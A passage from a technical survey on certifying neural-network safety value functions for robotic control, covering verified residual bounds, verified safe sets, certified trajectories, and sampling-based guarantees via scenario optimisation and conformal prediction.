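Raising γ reduces the first error but amplifies the second. With a residual of 0.001 m, the two thresholds would be 1.14 m and 1.11 m, so a discount factor closer to 1 helps only if training can also make the residual very small.

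The other discounted formula, which shrinks future margins towards zero, avoids this extra error. But it gives every safe state a value of 0 over an unlimited run, so no estimate within ε of the true value could exceed the threshold, and the test would certify no states.

A conventional grid solver can also produce a value with the wrong sign. Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos (*Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods*, 2022) computed safety values for a chase between two identical vehicles on a grid with 21 points per coordinate. In one state the computed value was +0.025, meaning the evader could escape. When they ran the computed policies from that state, the result was −0.01 and the pursuer caught the evader. A better evasion policy might still have worked, but the computed one was unsafe despite the positive value.

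Vertovec and colleagues then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to the difference between computed values and simulated outcomes. The typical error of the best fit was about 0.027, slightly more than the value that had the wrong sign. They also acknowledge that they have no reason to believe the errors follow a Gaussian distribution. The correction may improve the estimate, but it doesn't certify safety.

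### Why a small training loss is not enough

Training minimises an average squared residual over sampled states, but the bounds above depend on the largest residual over all states. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while upright, and a network assigns a value of 100 to every posture. In one posture out of a million, the robot has just fallen for good, so the true value is 0 and the residual is 100. The average squared residual is 100²/1,000,000 = 0.01, which looks like successful training, but the uniform value error is 100.

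The error also spreads to states where the residual is zero. Suppose that fifty steps before this fall, the robot is still upright but can no longer avoid falling. The network assigns a value of 100 to both this state and the next, so the residual here is zero and checking it would not reveal the error. The true value is 39.5, which makes the estimate 60.5 too high.

Adversarial training can also hide errors. The algorithm usually measures the residual against disturbances that its own adversary network chooses. If that network never finds the worst disturbance, the loss can be zero even though f lies far above V⁻. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* that their algorithm, like other deep reinforcement learning methods, often settles on a suboptimal solution with a training loss near zero. A proof therefore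 needs a separate check after training.

### Enclosures from a verified residual

The most direct check is to prove a bound on the residual over a whole region. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) does this for the problem of determining which states can reach a target. The cost is zero outside the target and negative inside it, and the control minimises the discounted total. The true value W is therefore negative exactly where some control can bring the system into the target, and zero elsewhere.

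Time is continuous, so the discount is a rate λ per second. If time is unlimited, the value satisfies

λW = min over u of { cost + ∇W · velocity }

where the velocity of the state depends on the control u. Adding a constant ε to W doesn't change its gradient ∇W, so the right side stays the same while the left side grows by λε. Solanki and colleagues call this the additive-offset identity: a constant value error of ε corresponds exactly to a constant error of λε in the equation. It is the continuous-time version of the constant offset that shrank from 1 to 0.99 in one step.

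Suppose the learned function Ŵ violates the equation by at most r anywhere. Shifting it down by r/λ then gives a lower bound on W, and shifting it up by r/λ gives an upper bound, provided that the error at the boundary is no larger. With ε = r/λ, this encloses the reachable set:

{ Ŵ < −ε } ⊆ { W < 0 } ⊆ { Ŵ ≤ ε }

Every state in the inner set can reach the target, and every state that can reach it lies in the outer set.

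To prove the limit r, they use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of formulas. The solver looks for a state where the residual exceeds r. If it proves that none exists, the limit holds throughout the region. If it finds one, they can add that state to the training data and try again, but this process may never produce a function that passes.

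The paper also describes a discrete-time check, which bounds the one-step residual and divides it by 1 − γ. It requires that no control can take the system out of the region within a step. A moving point near the edge of a box violates this condition, so the continuous-time check suits the paper's example better.

The example is a double integrator, a point on a line whose acceleration the control can set between −1 and 1. The region covers positions and velocities from −2.5 to 2.5, and λ is 1 per second. The trained network has two hidden layers of 40 units. It was converted into an explicit formula and passed to the solver dReal, which found no state with a residual above 0.1. The corresponding bound on the value error is 0.1/1 = 0.1.

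An error bound of 0.1 is loose for this problem. The cost is never below −0.5, so all true values lie between −0.5 and 0, and 0.1 is a fifth of that range. A state that needs t seconds to reach the target has a value of at least −0.5 × e⁻ᵗ, which is above −0.1 once t exceeds 1.6 seconds. Even an accurate network would leave such states out of the inner set, although a double integrator can reach the target from anywhere given unlimited time.

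The proof of the bound on the value error is also incomplete. The theorem requires a bound on the mismatch at the boundary, and the paper reports none for this experiment. A point at the edge that moves outwards leaves the box, so its value depends on costs in an area the solver hasn't checked. A separate numerical solution differed from the network by only about 0.01, which suggests the network is accurate but doesn't replace the missing bound.

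The outer set always contains the entire region, because W is never positive and a function within ε of W therefore never exceeds ε. The method can thus prove that a state reaches the target, but not that it fails to reach it. The formulation has a control but no adversarial disturbance. For a fixed policy, one could replace the control with the disturbance and make the target a set of failures. But the method couldn't then certify any state in the region as safe, because that would require the state to lie outside the outer set.

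### Verifying the safe set directly

A safety certificate doesn't need accurate values. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify only two properties of the set that a network f rates as safe. In terms of the safety margin m, for a fixed policy that takes the system from s to s′, they are:

- if f(s) ≥ 0, then m(s) ≥ 0
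- if f(s) ≥ 0, then f(s′) ≥ 0

(The paper itself uses negative values for safe states.) The first property means that no state in the set is a failure, and the second keeps every later state inside the set. Multiplying f by ten would make its value error large but leave both properties intact. The proof contains no factor of 1/(1 − γ) because it doesn't bound the distance between f and the true value.

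Pre-training, the first of three training stages, fits the network to the discounted safety equation at random states. The fitted network usually overestimates safety, partly because of the discount. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9 and steps of 0.1 s, the braking car would look safe from 5.8 m, less than half the distance it needs.

Adversarial training then searches for counterexamples in large batches and adjusts the network to remove them. An ordinary gradient search tends to get stuck at the boundary of the rated set, so Yang and colleagues redirect the search along the boundary, where most counterexamples lie. Removing counterexamples also tends to shrink the set. To counteract this, they lower the danger rating of any state that meets the constraint and enters the set in one step, since a valid set remains valid when such a state is added.

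Once the search finds almost no counterexamples, the last stage looks for the remaining ones with mixed integer linear programming. This method gives each ReLU unit a 0-or-1 variable for whether it is off or on. When every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to check, but n units could have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The solver either proves both properties or returns a counterexample, in which case the network goes back to adversarial training.

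To reduce the number of combinations, pre-training penalises the network when two neighbouring states switch on different units. This made a very large difference on Cersyve-9, the paper's collection of nine test problems with two to six state coordinates. The table gives the time for the final proof with and without the penalty, and the share of truly safe states that the verified network rates as safe, estimated from simulated runs of 100 steps.

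| Task | State coordinates | Proof with penalty | Proof without penalty | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 0.5 s | 2.1 s | 94% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 11.6 s | 2,597.5 s | 91% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 2.9 s | two-hour limit exceeded | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 171.5 s | two-hour limit exceeded | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 311.9 s | two-hour limit exceeded | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 5.5 s | 178.3 s | 40% |

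The full method produced a verified network for all nine tasks. The largest task, a robot arm with three joints, needed 15 verification attempts and about 14 minutes of adjustment. The final proof was quick because the arm's dynamics are linear. Without the step that counteracts shrinking, the arm's safe set disappeared and the cart-pole network recognised only 1.4 percent of the safe states.

Success isn't guaranteed on other tasks. Yang and colleagues list four ways training can fail: the search keeps finding counterexamples that training can't remove, it misses counterexamples that the solver then finds, the solver runs out of time, or the safe set shrinks to nothing. They expect these problems to persist as the number of state coordinates grows.

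A verified network can identify unsafe states that an unverified one misses. Other researchers had already used an unverified network as a safety filter on a real robot dog. In one simulated run, it rated the starting state as safe, but the run ended in a constraint violation. The verified network rated every state on the same run as unsafe.

However, the proof for the robot dog applies to a model of the robot. For systems with nonlinear dynamics, the method fits a ReLU network to the dynamics, then verifies f against that network. The proof doesn't cover the difference between the fitted and the original dynamics, or any disturbance. A margin could cover both. If the real next state is always within distance κ of the predicted one, and f has Lipschitz constant K, it's enough to require f ≥ Kκ at the predicted state. But κ would have to be a proven bound for every state in the set, which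 a small average prediction error doesn't provide.

### Certifying runs instead of values

Li and colleagues train a value function and a policy for a system that has to reach a target without violating constraints on the way. Their proof doesn't use the value function, so its error can't affect the guarantee. They simulate one run of the learned policy without disturbances, record its controls, and bound how far a disturbed run with the same controls can drift from the simulated one.

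Suppose the real starting state is within distance ρ of the simulated one and no disturbance is larger than d_max. Let L_x and L_d be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics with respect to the state and the disturbance. After t steps, the two runs are at most

Δₜ = L_xᵗ ρ + L_d d_max (1 + L_x + … + L_xᵗ⁻¹)

apart. If the simulated run has a safety margin of m at step t and the margin function has Lipschitz constant L_m, the disturbed run still has a margin of at least m − L_m Δₜ. The same calculation shows whether the disturbed run has reached the target. If the margins stay positive until then, the certificate covers the whole ball of starting states with radius ρ.

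The drift limits how long a certified run can be. If L_x is 1.05, an initial uncertainty of 0.1 grows to 0.21 after 15 steps and to 13 after 100. A second version of the method uses second-order cone programming, an efficiently solvable type of convex optimisation. It encloses the possible states using linear bounds on the dynamics, then finds the lowest margin within that enclosure. This takes longer but can give tighter results, since it doesn't use the Lipschitz constants of the margin and target functions.

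In the proof, the system replays the recorded controls without reacting to the disturbance. This usually makes the bound pessimistic, because feedback would correct some of the drift. It also means the certificate doesn't directly cover the learned policy, which would choose different actions as soon as the state changed. An operator who wants the guarantee has to apply the recorded controls.

The main test was a race between two small drones, whose positions and velocities make up a 12-dimensional state. The controlled drone starts behind and has to overtake the other one and fly through a gate with a radius of 0.3 m, while avoiding the air disturbed by the other drone's propellers. The other drone's acceleration may differ from its expected value by up to 0.1 m/s².

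In simulations with random disturbances, the learned policy succeeded from 88.9 percent of the starting states that the learned value function rated as good, and from 100 percent of the states certified by cone programming. The failures occurred even though the disturbances were not the worst possible. In a simulated highway overtaking task with 10 state coordinates, the corresponding rates were 99.2 and 100 percent.

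For the hardware test, Li and colleagues chose 50 starting states from the certified set. The drone completed the manoeuvre from all 50, not counting a few crashes that they attributed to weak batteries or to natural light that disrupted the motion-tracking cameras. Excluding these crashes is reasonable in a test of the theorem, because neither problem was in the uncertainty set. In practice, though, a certified drone can still crash from causes outside the set.

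### Knowledge of the dynamics and cost in high dimensions

The three methods need different information about the system.

| | Verified residual | Verified safe set | Certified runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the dynamics | a formula, with the best control in closed form | a piecewise linear formula or a fitted ReLU network | a simulator and proven Lipschitz constants or linear bounds |
| Disturbance | none | none | any up to a fixed size |
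| Length of the guarantee | set by the discount and the error bound | unlimited | 15 and 30 steps in the tests |
| Most state coordinates tested | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Certified runs require the least detailed description, but someone still has to prove the Lipschitz constants, which is difficult for a legged robot.

The computation needed for the first two methods can grow exponentially with the number of state coordinates, because the solver has to rule out counterexamples in an entire region. Certifying one run needs computation that grows only polynomially with the number of coordinates and steps. Li and colleagues could do this about ten times per second for balls of radius 0.1, fast enough to check the area around a drone's current state in flight.

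The number of such balls needed to cover a whole region grows exponentially with the dimension. Judging by area alone, a square with sides of length 1 needs at least 32 balls of radius 0.1. The corresponding box in 12 dimensions needs at least 750 billion. The method avoids this growth only if we accept a guarantee for just the states the robot actually visits.

Faster verification may extend the first two methods. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) check networks that serve as barrier functions for continuous-time systems. The condition they verify involves the network's gradient multiplied by the dynamics, so they extend linear bound propagation from the network's output to its gradient. Like α,β-CROWN, their method splits any region where the bounds are too loose.

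On one test problem, this method took 1.7 seconds, and dReal took 635 seconds on the same network. On another, it took 25 seconds and dReal ran out of time. It also verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, on a graphics card with only 6 gigabytes of memory. The hardest problem still required about three million regions and 36 minutes.

The residual that Solanki and colleagues check also combines a network's gradient with the dynamics, so the same technique could probably replace dReal in their check. Vertovec and colleagues list reachability certificates as future work. A faster check would allow larger networks and smaller residuals, but the outer set would still contain the whole region, because that problem comes from how the value function is defined.

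## What can sampled trajectories guarantee?

The computation needed to prove that a whole region is safe can grow exponentially with the number of state coordinates. Running the policy from randomly drawn states takes far less computation, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the dimension. However, a small share of the certified states may be unsafe, and there is a small probability that the sample was misleading.

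### Two probabilities

Suppose a learned safety value rates a set S of states as safe. We draw N states independently and uniformly from S, run the policy from each, and find that every run stays safe. Let ε now stand for the largest share of unsafe states we will accept. If more than ε of S were unsafe, a random run would stay safe with probability below 1 − ε, and all N runs would do so with probability below (1 − ε)^N. We therefore choose N so that

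(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

A set with too many unsafe states then passes the test with probability at most β. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, N must be at least 13,809. After that many runs without a failure, we can claim with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that at most 0.1 percent of S is unsafe.

If k of the N runs fail, the condition becomes

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures when a share ε of the set is unsafe.

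Lowering the violation rate ε requires many more sampled trajectories than raising the confidence 1 − β. Reducing ε tenfold multiplies the number of trajectories N by ten, while reducing β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles it.

### Raising the threshold until the failures stop

*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses this test to correct a learned safety value f. The ideal correction is the highest value that f gives to any state from which the policy fails. Every state with a higher value is safe under the policy. Finding the ideal correction exactly would require searching all states, so the paper uses *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition on a random sample.

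Each round draws N states whose learned value lies above the current threshold and runs the policy from all of them. If any run fails, the threshold rises to the highest learned value among the failures, and a new round begins with fresh states. The procedure stops after a round without failures. Repeating the test makes a bad set more likely to pass by luck, so each round uses a larger sample to compensate. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, Lin and Bansal use 75,683 runs per round, about twice the 36,823 that a single test needs.

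The first test used a simulated car that moves at a constant 0.6 m/s and has to steer around a circle of radius 0.25 m. Stopping training after 8,000 of the usual 100,000 rounds gave a deliberately poor value function. The correction took four iterations and raised the threshold to 0.37. Among a million new states in the corrected set, three led to a collision. With full training, the threshold was −0.0016, so the corrected set was slightly larger than the learned one.

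A single threshold applies the correction for the largest error to every state. In the poorly trained network, the errors were concentrated around one heading of the car. Lin and Bansal trained a second network to predict where the errors were, used its predictions to divide the states into ten groups, and corrected each group separately. This increased the certified volume by 35 percent.

For three such cars that must avoid one another, a system with nine state coordinates, the correction removed 26 percent of the learned safe set. One high-valued failure is enough to force a large cut. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), Lin and Bansal therefore allow some failures and use the formula with k. On the three-car problem, allowing no failures gave a certified volume of 0.56, with at most 0.001 percent unsafe. Allowing 731 failures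 in 3,684,118 runs increased the volume to 0.81, with at most 0.026 percent unsafe.

Retraining the network on the outcomes of simulated runs can help further. In a rocket-landing task with no-go zones, no part of the original learned set met a limit of 0.01 percent, but after retraining, a set with a volume of 0.19 met it.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses the sizes of the errors instead of the number of failures. For each sampled state, we calculate a score, such as the learned safety value minus the smallest margin in the actual run. A high score means the network overestimated safety. If a new state comes from the same distribution as the sample, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all the scores.

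With 99 sampled states, for example, the new score is among the five highest of the 100 with probability 5 percent. The 95th smallest sampled score is therefore an upper bound on the new error with probability at least 95 percent. Subtracting this score from the learned value gives a lower bound on the true margin. The argument requires only *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the states, including the new one, would not change their joint probability.

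The 95 percent is an average over the sample and the new state, so the true coverage for a particular sample may be higher or lower. Lin and Bansal account for this variation and obtain the same formula in N, k, ε and β as before. They also prove that, in general, the usual form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation.

A bound on the error across all states is weaker than a bound on the unsafe share of the certified set. If the bound fails for 1 percent of all states, the certified set contains 10 percent of all states, and every failure lies in that set, then 10 percent of the set could be unsafe. Lin and Bansal avoid this problem by sampling from within the set they want to certify.

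### Applications in larger systems

A better value function needs a smaller correction. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) trains a neural network value function with help from model predictive control, which plans by simulating possible control sequences. From each of many random states, the planner tries 100 sequences, keeps the one with the largest safety margin and searches around it again, for ten rounds in total. The network learns to match these margins and satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

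Without the planner's examples, training on the equation alone sometimes produced a useless solution. For a drone that only moves up and down, the true safe set fills 26.2 percent of the state space, but the verified set was empty. The guided network recovered 24.6 percent. Guidance raised the verified share from 0 to 76.1 percent for a racing car with seven state coordinates, and from 71.3 to 93.7 percent for a 13-coordinate quadrotor. In a 40-coordinate test problem, the network recovered 97.1 percent of the true set. That problem is unusually simple for its size because one coordinate influences the other 39, which don't influence each other.

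The certificates for the racing car and the quadrotor cover one second of motion. In a longer test, Feng and colleagues used the car's value function as a safety filter for 30 runs of 25 seconds. None ended in a collision, while the unfiltered controller crashed every time. However, 30 runs without a failure show only that the collision probability per run is below 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

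*Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) applies the conformal correction to a value function that also takes a setting for how aggressively the filter may act. The researchers sampled three million starting states of the three-car problem and chose safety levels between 98.5 and 99.5 percent so that rare outliers wouldn't shrink the set too much. At the most aggressive setting, the uncorrected network wrongly rated the start as safe in 2.2 percent of simulated tests with the filter. The correction reduced this to zero, but the network then wrongly rated the start as unsafe in 16 percent of tests.

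In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) train five value functions for a simulated car that overtakes another despite oncoming traffic. They calibrate each function on 10,000 states and subtract the resulting error bound from its values. An ordinary controller drives until the corrected value of the next state reaches zero, and then a learned safe policy takes over. In the ensemble version, the safe policy takes over only when all five corrected values are zero or lower, and the network with the highest value supplies the action.

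| Method | System | State coordinates | Sampled states | Threshold shift | Certified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Bansal, no failures | three cars | 9 | 75,683 per round | not reported | 26% smaller than the learned set |
| Lin and Bansal, failures allowed | three cars | 9 | 3,684,118 | not reported | volume 0.81 |
| Feng and colleagues | racing car | 7 | not reported | 0.12 | 76.1% of the state space |
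| Feng and colleagues | quadrotor | 13 | not reported | not reported | 93.7% of the state space |
| Kim and colleagues | three cars | 9 | 3 million | shown only as a curve | volume not reported |
| Tabbara and colleagues | overtaking car | 10 | 10,000 | 0.87 to 2.37 | volume not reported |

A larger shift didn't always make the overtaking car safer. The network with the largest shift, 2.37, had violations in 22 percent of 50 runs, while the one with the smallest shift had them in 2 percent. Tabbara and colleagues explain that the larger shift switches control to the safe policy earlier, in states that were rare in that policy's training. The ensemble had violations in 4 percent of runs, and the ordinary controller alone in 46 percent.

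Another weakness of the calibration is that it compares the learned value with a discounted safety value, which can be positive even when the run ends in a failure, as the braking car showed. Tabbara and colleagues therefore test the finished filter separately by drawing new starting states and counting the runs that ever enter the failure set. Two failures in 50 runs give a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about 12 percent on the failure probability.

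### Bounds on the return

Sampled runs can also supply the lower bound on V(s) that the disturbance-gap certificate needs. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) bounds the average cost of a run, its CVaR and the probability of failure. The failure bound uses the earlier formula with N and k. The bounds on average cost and CVaR also work for returns if we treat a low return as a high cost.

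With n independent runs, the observed share of returns up to any given level is unlikely to be much too low. With probability at least 1 − δ, it falls short of the true share by at most

e = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

at every level. To get a lower bound on the average, we take a share e of the probability away from the best runs and assign it the lowest possible return. Suppose that returns can't be below 0, and that out of 1,000 runs from the same state, 900 return 270 and 100 return 0. The observed average is 243. For 95 percent confidence, e is 0.0387, and the lower bound is (0.9 − 0.0387) × 270 ≈ 232.6. If a separate proof limits the disturbance gap to 30, the worst-case value is at least 202.6 with the same confidence.

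The bound requires knowing the lowest possible return. Otherwise, one extremely bad run in a million could make the true average arbitrarily low, and 1,000 runs would probably miss it. Applying the bound to Hopper would first require limiting the robot's backward speed, as with the VFR.

The same margin has a larger effect on the CVaR because it applies to a smaller part of the distribution. In the example, the worst fifth of the runs has an average return of 135, but the lower bound is only 82.8. As with CPPO's constraint, this bound also holds for the average return under any disturbance that makes no run more than five times as likely, so undisturbed runs can certify a worst case over disturbances of this kind.

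Vincent and colleagues tested their bounds on Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. They calculated each bound 1,000 times, using a new batch of 100 runs each time and an allowed error rate δ of 20 percent. Each bound held at least 80 percent of the time. They warn against choosing the best of several policies and then reporting its bound without a correction, because that policy may have had a lucky sample. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of policies.

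### The disturbances in the sampled runs

Most of these safety certificates don't cover disturbances. In both of their papers, Lin and Bansal simulate systems without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Feng and colleagues also name them as an open problem. Kim and colleagues and Tabbara and colleagues use dynamics without disturbances in their experiments. In Tabbara and colleagues' task, the other cars start at random speeds and keep them.

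Vincent and colleagues allow random disturbances, such as uncertain friction or mass, and assume that the simulator draws them from the true distribution. Their bounds on the average and on the failure probability therefore cover typical disturbances, weighted by how often they occur, and the worst case can be very different.

Suppose a network rates every distance between 11.5 and 50 m as safe for the braking car at 10 m/s. Under the worst disturbance the car needs 12.5 m to stop, so 2.6 percent of these states are unsafe. We try to find them with 13,809 runs, drawing a new random disturbance between −1 and 1 m/s² every tenth of a second. These disturbances mostly cancel out, so the stopping distance stays near 10 m, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 m. Almost certainly no run fails, so the network passes a test for a violation rate below 0.1 percent.

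If each run instead keeps one random slope throughout, about 0.22 percent of runs fail, which is enough to reveal the problem. Both tests use the same range of disturbances but sample it differently.

A trained adversary could choose the disturbances, although none of these experiments used one. The certificate would then cover only that adversary, which may not have found the worst disturbance. If it had learned to push with only 0.8 m/s², cars would stop failing at 11.9 m, so the correction would end there and leave the distances between 11.9 and 12.5 m in the certified set. More runs would make us more certain about this adversary but not about a stronger one.

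Replacing each simulated run with a proof would solve this problem. Li and colleagues' certified drone runs cover every disturbance up to a fixed size. Suppose we draw states at random, attempt such a proof for each, and count every unsuccessful attempt as a failure. The formula with N and k then bounds the share of states without a worst-case guarantee. At ten proofs per second, 13,809 attempts would take about 23 minutes. The guarantee would again apply only to the recorded controls.

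Another option is to include the worst case in the value function. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) combines conformal prediction with a value function for a system that has to estimate its own state. The value function takes the minimum over a bounded set of disturbances to that estimate, so the safe set doesn't depend on which disturbances occurred in simulation. But this again requires solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which is difficult in high dimensions.

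### One-step checks at sampled states

Sampling can also test a barrier function f, whose safe set is the set of states where f ≥ 0. One draws states from this set and checks whether the next state is still in it, without simulating whole runs. As with the verified safe sets, if f is at least Kκ at the next state, where K is the Lipschitz constant of f, then that state remains in the safe set under every disturbance that moves it by at most κ.

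A small error rate per step can add up over a run. If 13,809 checks succeed, at most 0.1 percent of the sampled set can leave it in one step, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. Over 1,000 steps, the total probability of leaving could be up to 100 percent. To limit the total to 1 percent, the rate per step must be at most 0.001 percent, which takes about 1.4 million checks. This calculation assumes that the robot's states have the same distribution at every step as in the sample.

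### The states in the sample

A uniform sample weights every part of the certified set by its volume, but a robot doesn't visit all parts equally often. Suppose the corrected set for the braking car runs from 12.47 to 50 m. The unsafe states between 12.47 and 12.5 m make up only 0.08 percent of the set, so it satisfies a limit of 0.1 percent. But if a safety filter lets the car keep its speed until it reaches the threshold, the car starts to brake at 12.47 m every time, and under the worst disturbance every run ends in a collision. This happens even though the certificate is correct, because the filter keeps taking the car to the few states where the network is wrong.

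In general, if the robot is at most C times as likely as a sampled run to start in any part of the set, its failure probability is at most C × ε. C can grow with the number of state coordinates, so the number of runs needed can again depend on dimension. Suppose a robot with 11 state coordinates uses only half the range of each. These states fill 1/2,048 of the volume, or about 0.05 percent, so all of them could be unsafe under a certificate with ε = 0.1 percent. To guarantee that at most 1 percent of them are unsafe, we would need about 2.8 million runs without a failure. If the robot uses a tenth of each range, we would need about 10¹⁴.

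It is therefore better to sample starting states from the distribution expected in use, as Tabbara and colleagues do in their final test. If the real and sampled distributions differ by a TV distance of 0.05, the failure probability can still exceed the certified limit by up to 5 percentage points. Vincent and colleagues also give versions of their bounds that hold for a specified difference between simulation and reality.

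The policy used in deployment also has to match the one used for calibration. Kim and colleagues calibrated their networks with runs of the learned safe policy. When this policy alone controlled the three cars, the uncorrected network never wrongly rated a start as safe. The 2.2 percent error rate appeared when a goal-seeking controller drove the cars and the filter only modified its actions. In tests with real wheeled robots, the most aggressive setting led to 1.8 collisions per minute, of which 0.8 occurred inside the region used for training. Each hardware trial lasted 60 seconds, while the networks were trained for a one-second horizon.

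Correcting a filter creates a circular problem, because a new threshold changes the policy, and the new policy visits different states. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* deals with policy changes by widening the conformal error bound. The 2025 paper requires

new bound ≥ old bound + b × largest change in the policy's action

where b limits how strongly a change in the policy can alter the trajectories. If b is 5 and no action changes by more than 0.02, the bound grows by 0.1. This works well for small, gradual updates. A filter that switches between two controllers can change its action abruptly at states near the threshold, so even a slight shift may require a much wider bound.

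*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead adjusts the threshold while the robot is running. After each step, the method compares the learned safety value from before the step with the updated value at the state the robot reached, and uses the difference to set the next threshold, so the threshold adapts when the distribution of states changes. The guarantee limits how often, on average, the robot takes actions that the learned value function rates as unsafe, so a robot can stay within the limit and still crash if that function overestimates safety.
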